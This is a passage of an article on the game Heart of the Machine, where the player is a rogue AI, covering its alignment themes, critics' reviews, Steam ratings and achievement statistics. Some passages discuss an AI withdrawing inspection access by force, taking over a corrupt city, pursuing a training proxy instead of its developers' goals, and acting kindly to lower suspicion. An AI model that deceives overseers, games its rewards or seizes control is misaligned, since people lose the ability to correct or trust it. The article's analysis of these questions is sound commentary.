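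Researchers in AI safety want people to be able to inspect the inner workings of a powerful system, because its behaviour may not reveal its goals. In this game, the AI grants this access as a favour and can withdraw it by force.

### Who oversees the machine

The AI survives its early crimes because someone hopes to make money from it. Hafer writes in PC Gamer that the corporation that unleashed the AI wants to see what it becomes and whether there is a profit in it, which she found believable. Neither she nor PCGamesN names the corporation, but Vorsiber is the obvious candidate. Achievements on the Epic Games Store show that the AI can partner with "Vorsiber Atomic" and can, against its better judgment, trade Vorsiber its design for the Predator android. Other factions may be waiting too. According to the store's description of the game, several powerful factions keep their distance at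 first, each hoping to use the AI, and their hesitation gives it time to establish itself.

The encounters that follow look more like commercial negotiation than supervision. Vorsiber sends Magistrates to meet the AI, until a player persuades the company's Chief Legal Officer that the AI is a kind of legal savant and the officer bars further meetings. If the AI does something extreme enough, Inquisitors arrive. A player can anger Vorsiber so much that the final doom arrives at roughly turn 200 instead of turn 1,000, before the second doom was due. The company can punish the AI, but it never tries in these encounters to find out what the AI wants or to correct it.

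Correction by Vorsiber might not help anyone. An AI that did exactly what Vorsiber asked would be well aligned with its overseer but disastrous for the city. Park seems wary of obedience in general, judging by the title of the achievement for obeying the humans in the laboratory, "Overly Compliant". More than a quarter of players have earned it.

Park chose to build "the evilest society" he could, which makes this point easy to make, perhaps too easy. The society's history, as Garst relates it, includes a third world war, cyber warfare between corporations and a mass exodus to other planets. This setting also makes the game playable, because a competent and decent government would shut the AI down within a few turns. Players mostly don't have to fear the law when they do terrible things, so any restraint they show is their own choice.

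But a society this bad makes almost any takeover look like an improvement, so a player facing Vorsiber seldom needs to take objections to the machine's plans seriously. The harder case for alignment is a flawed but decent society and an AI that is sure it could do better, because that AI would have to take seriously the possibility that the people who object are right.

Some of the victims do make the moral question difficult again. Players who kill eight Citizen Advocates for their equipment learn from the achievement's description that this probably does not put them on the right side of history. The corruption of the city's rulers does not excuse robbing people who, judging by their name, speak for its residents.

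### What the game leaves out

The game's largest omission is training. Developers shape a modern AI's values by running it on enormous numbers of examples and tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than by writing the values in line by line. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a system may learn to pursue the score instead. Its behaviour can look the same either way until a situation arises in which the two goals require different actions. None of this can happen to the Machine Intelligence, whose values formed during a human childhood.

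If the game has a parallel to AI training, it is in the rewards players receive. The Epic Games Store gives 10 experience points for building a nexus of Torment Vessels. A player who builds one for the points causes suffering without valuing it, because a designer attached a reward to doing so. Park has not drawn this comparison, and the parallel is probably an accident of how stores reward players.

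The game also leaves out misread instructions, which are common in stories about AI. In those stories, a machine follows an order to the letter with disastrous results, as the paperclip maximiser does. In the game's laboratory scene, the AI fully understands the request and has misgivings about it, so the only decision left is whether to obey.

Playing as the AI also hides the hardest part of oversight, which is working out an AI's intentions from its behavior. An AI that shelters the homeless out of kindness acts the same as one that does so to lower suspicion, and the people of the city have no reliable way to tell them apart. The player always knows the AI's motive, because the player decides what it does and why.

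The best defense of the game is that well-meaning players can cause harm that they discover only late. Their good values do not prevent this harm, because the machine knows too little about the city it is changing. A real AI with excellent goals could fail in the same way, and few games make the experience so personal.

Still, ignorance is a different fault from having the wrong goals. A player who learns of the harm may well want to repair it, while a paperclip maximiser that learned of it would have no reason to change anything. Ignorance also has less serious consequences in the game than it would elsewhere, since a player who has ruined one city can wake up in another and remember what they learned.

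## How critics and players responded

Critics liked *Heart of the Machine*, but few gave it a score. The review aggregator OpenCritic lists only two: 79 out of 100 from PC Gamer on 3 March 2026, and 7.5 out of 10 from the Slovak site Sector.sk six days later. Wand gave it 9 out of 10. Gaming Cypher gave version 1.0 "11/10", but its reviewer admits to struggling not to gush, so that score is best taken as a fan's recommendation.

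### Praise and fatigue

Critics agree most about the game's originality. Fraser Brown, who has played 4X games extensively, wrote in PC Gamer that the genre had become too conformist and that the demo was a welcome exception. Game8's reviewer wrote the harshest review of the early-access version but still found the premise fresh and spent hours trying to shape society in secret.

Critics also praised the writing. Leana Hafer, reviewing the game for PC Gamer, thought the writing and scenario design stood out, and compared the structure to *Sunless Sea*, an exploration game that tells its story in many short written episodes. One of her examples is a set of virtual afterlives in which corrupt executives can spend eternity in hell while everyone else goes somewhere pleasant. Dominic Tarason, previewing the early-access version for PC Gamer, liked the small stories best. They reminded him of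 *Crusader Kings*, a historical strategy game about rulers and their families that also combines statistics with multiple-choice scenes.

Hafer complained mainly about upkeep. The cap on units keeps the number of androids manageable, but she had so many resources to balance that upkeep became a chore after a few hundred turns. The interface often didn't help her find out what had gone wrong. Starting again in a new timeline gave her some relief, but players can't do this until they unlock time travel.

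According to OpenCritic's English summary, Branislav Kohút of Sector.sk similarly found the game "interesting, but also tedious", and thought its unfamiliar systems took patience to learn.

### Does the game explain itself?

Wand disagrees with most other critics about how hard the game is to learn. Its reviewer calls the teaching empathetic and the interface "smart". The screen starts with no controls, and an optional tour adds them one at a time, so the player learns each one before the next appears. One tooltip tells players that feeling uncomfortable is natural and that they should be kind to themselves. The reviewer admits only that a player who hides everything inside existing buildings can struggle to find those buildings again, because they have no consistent appearance.

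Game8's reviewer also thought the prologue explained things excellently, but had trouble from chapter one onwards. Units had 13 statistics and nine abilities. The reviewer discovered only by accident that a Neuroweave Factory has to go inside an existing building. Another time, a unit attacked someone the reviewer wanted to talk to, because conversation requires standing very close. The in-game handbook covered most of this, but the reviewer called reading it "the true enemy" because it took so long.

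Wand's reviewer is probably too generous about how well the game explains itself. Kohút reviewed it more than a year after Game8 did and still thought it should have explained many activities better. But the difference between Wand's and Game8's reviewers may partly be one of temperament, since the first enjoyed being disoriented and the second did not. Temperament may also partly explain the disagreement over the graphics. Humans appear as plain silhouettes, which Tarason counted among the weaker parts of a game made mostly by one man. Wand's reviewer thought the silhouettes made people seem dreamlike and unknowable, as they might to a machine.

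### From early access to version 1.0

Complaints about the interface became milder over time. Brown called it "a mess" in the demo, but added that *RimWorld* and *Dwarf Fortress*, two admired simulation games, get away with similar faults. Tarason called it "a bit of a bear" at the start of early access. By version 1.0, Hafer found it "functional, just not outstanding". Each of them judged a different version, so their opinions are only loose evidence of improvement, but they fit the amount of work Park did.

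Park released more than sixty updates in fourteen months, and the change logs fill over 250 pages, according to Gaming Cypher. Its reviewer, who had played both versions, says he completely rebuilt the prologue. The old one taught the rules but did little to convey what it meant to be the first machine of its kind, alone and in hiding. Park also rebuilt the later chapters and added "leverage", which lets players put pressure on markets, courts and supply chains without raising a large army.

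The endings came last. In PC Gamer, a month before version 1.0, Rick Lane quoted Park admitting that players had found the endings of his earlier games lacklustre, usually just "you win, go play again". Park thought a game with this much story needed proper payoffs. He compared version 1.0 to the core trilogy of a longer series, and was still considering how to add to it without making the original seem incomplete.

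The result, Kinship, came out seven months later, and Tarason covered the release in a news article without a score. He thought *Heart of the Machine* might be one of the year's most interesting games and found it often very funny. He now considered his earlier comparison with *Crusader Kings* mostly accurate but "reductive". He also guessed that most of his readers had never heard of the game, which would help explain why so few outlets had reviewed it.

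### The Steam rating

Buyers on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, have been more enthusiastic than professional critics. When version 1.0 launched in March, Notebookcheck (2026) reported that 93 per cent of user reviews were positive. Four months later, Notebookcheck's *This 4X city-builder RPG, loved by 91% of players* (2026) put the share at 91 per cent in its headline but at 87.66 per cent, from more than 2,000 reviews, in its text.

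The lower figure is probably the adjusted rating from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's data and that the article cites for the game's price. SteamDB moves every game's score towards 50 per cent, and moves it further when there are fewer reviews. A game with 2,000 reviews, 91 per cent of them positive, gets a rating of about 87 per cent.

A Steam rating also measures something different from a critic's score. It is the percentage of user reviews that recommend the game, so a buyer who shared all of Hafer's reservations but still recommended it would count as fully positive. An approval rate of 91 per cent is therefore compatible with a typical critic's score of 79.

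### What critics wrote about real AI

Hafer opens her review by saying that it is difficult to imagine AI being a net good for humanity, but she began to see some merits when the game put her in charge of one and let her do mostly what she liked. For example, she sent a squad of killer androids after slumlords, and she jokingly asks what negative consequences that could possibly have. The joke undercuts those merits by showing that the AI seems good to Hafer because it does what she wants, while the tenants and slumlords have no say.

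Other critics used the game to mock generative AI, software that produces text and images after training on human work. Brown listed his machine's thefts and infiltrations and called them "a lot more impressive than plagiarising and generating shit art". Gaming Cypher's reviewer would rather accept the game as an overlord than a "plagiarizing chatbot". Both complaints are about copying and have little to do with whether a powerful AI would be dangerous.

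Lane thinks that if modern AI ever destroyed the world, it would more likely do so by accident than by design. In his example, someone asks for a history of nuclear tests, and the AI misunderstands, launches the missiles and apologises in an infuriating tone. He prefers AI as a fictional bogeyman and recommends the game as catharsis. This makes sense, since the game leaves out misread instructions, the fault that worries him. A third possibility is that an AI understands exactly what it is doing and does it on purpose, but someone made a mistake in giving it the goal, as with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

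Hooded Horse, the game's publisher, shares the critics' dislike of AI-generated assets. Its chief executive, Tim Bender, said its contracts now forbid them, according to GamesRadar+. In PC Gamer's *'We will f\*ck up'*, he explained that the ban includes temporary art because it can end up in the finished product. *Clair Obscur*, a role-playing game from another company, went on sale with AI-generated placeholder textures still in it. Bender doesn't police his developers because he believes they agree with him. He still expects some AI art to slip through, usually from freelancers, and promises to remove any that is found.

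The PC Gamer article does not mention *Heart of the Machine*, and Arcen may have signed its contract before the clause existed. Park has joked about the subject in the game, where players earn the achievement "True To Your Name" by mass-producing "AI slop", the usual insult for low-quality AI-generated material, to feed an entire city.

### What players chose

The achievement figures below come from the Epic Games Store and date from June 2026.

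| What players had done | Share | Players, if the total is 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Woken without killing anyone | 91% | 59 |
| Finished the prologue | 71% | 46 |
| Stolen from the working class with a wiretap | 46% | 30 |
| Obeyed the humans in the laboratory | 28% | 18 |
| Woken by killing | 26% | 17 |
| Adopted a cat and built it a house | 22% | 14 |
| "Solved homelessness" | 14% | 9 |
| Murdered ten thousand people | 9% | 6 |
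| Reached intelligence class 4 | 8% | 5 |
| Built a nexus of Torment Vessels | 3% | 2 |

The last column is an inference, because Epic does not state how many players the shares are based on. Values such as 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 per cent recur in the list, while 1, 4, 7 and 10 are missing. A group of 65 people would produce this pattern, because one player would be 1.5 per cent, rounded to 2, and two would be 3.1 per cent, rounded to 3. Groups of 64 or 66 would not produce all the same values. The figures therefore seem to describe about 65 people, a tiny part of an audience that has written more than 2,000 reviews on Steam.

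A single player in this group would appear as 2 per cent, so nobody in the group had earned the many achievements listed at 0 per cent. Players outside it may well have earned them. In such lists, a zero normally includes a few players whose share has been rounded down.

The first and fifth rows add up to 117 per cent because players can replay or reload the opening. If 59 of 65 people had spared everyone and 17 had killed, at least 11 had done both and at most six had only ever killed.

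The opening is the best evidence of what players prefer, because everyone reaches it and sparing people takes little effort. But the figures don't show which choice each player made first, and they may also count players who obeyed the humans as having woken without killing.

Later achievements depend heavily on how far a player has got. Nineteen of the 65 players had not finished the prologue. Only five had reached class 4, and nobody had reached chapter four or won the game in any of the seven ways. Hardly any had got far enough to try reducing the population to zero, so the fact that none had done it doesn't show that they were merciful.

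The difference between the number of players who solved homelessness and the number who murdered ten thousand people is equally weak evidence. The difference is three players, and some people may have done both. Players can provide housing early, whereas killing on that scale takes time and equipment. The early-access bug in the homelessness project may also have inflated its share.

Park's impression was bleaker. He told Garst in February 2025, days after early access began, that players usually kill everyone. The Epic figures do not support "usually", since six of the 65 players had murdered ten thousand people and none had emptied a city. But Park was describing other players and a much earlier version. He may also have meant people who pursue utopia or extermination to the end, and nobody in the Epic group had finished.

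The evidence better supports his explanation that killing is easier. Almost everyone spared the people in the laboratory, where doing so was easy. Only three players had finished the prologue and chapter one without murdering anyone. Seven have an achievement for completing chapter one without letting anyone die of exposure, so most of the players known to have finished it had murdered someone, including at least four of those seven.
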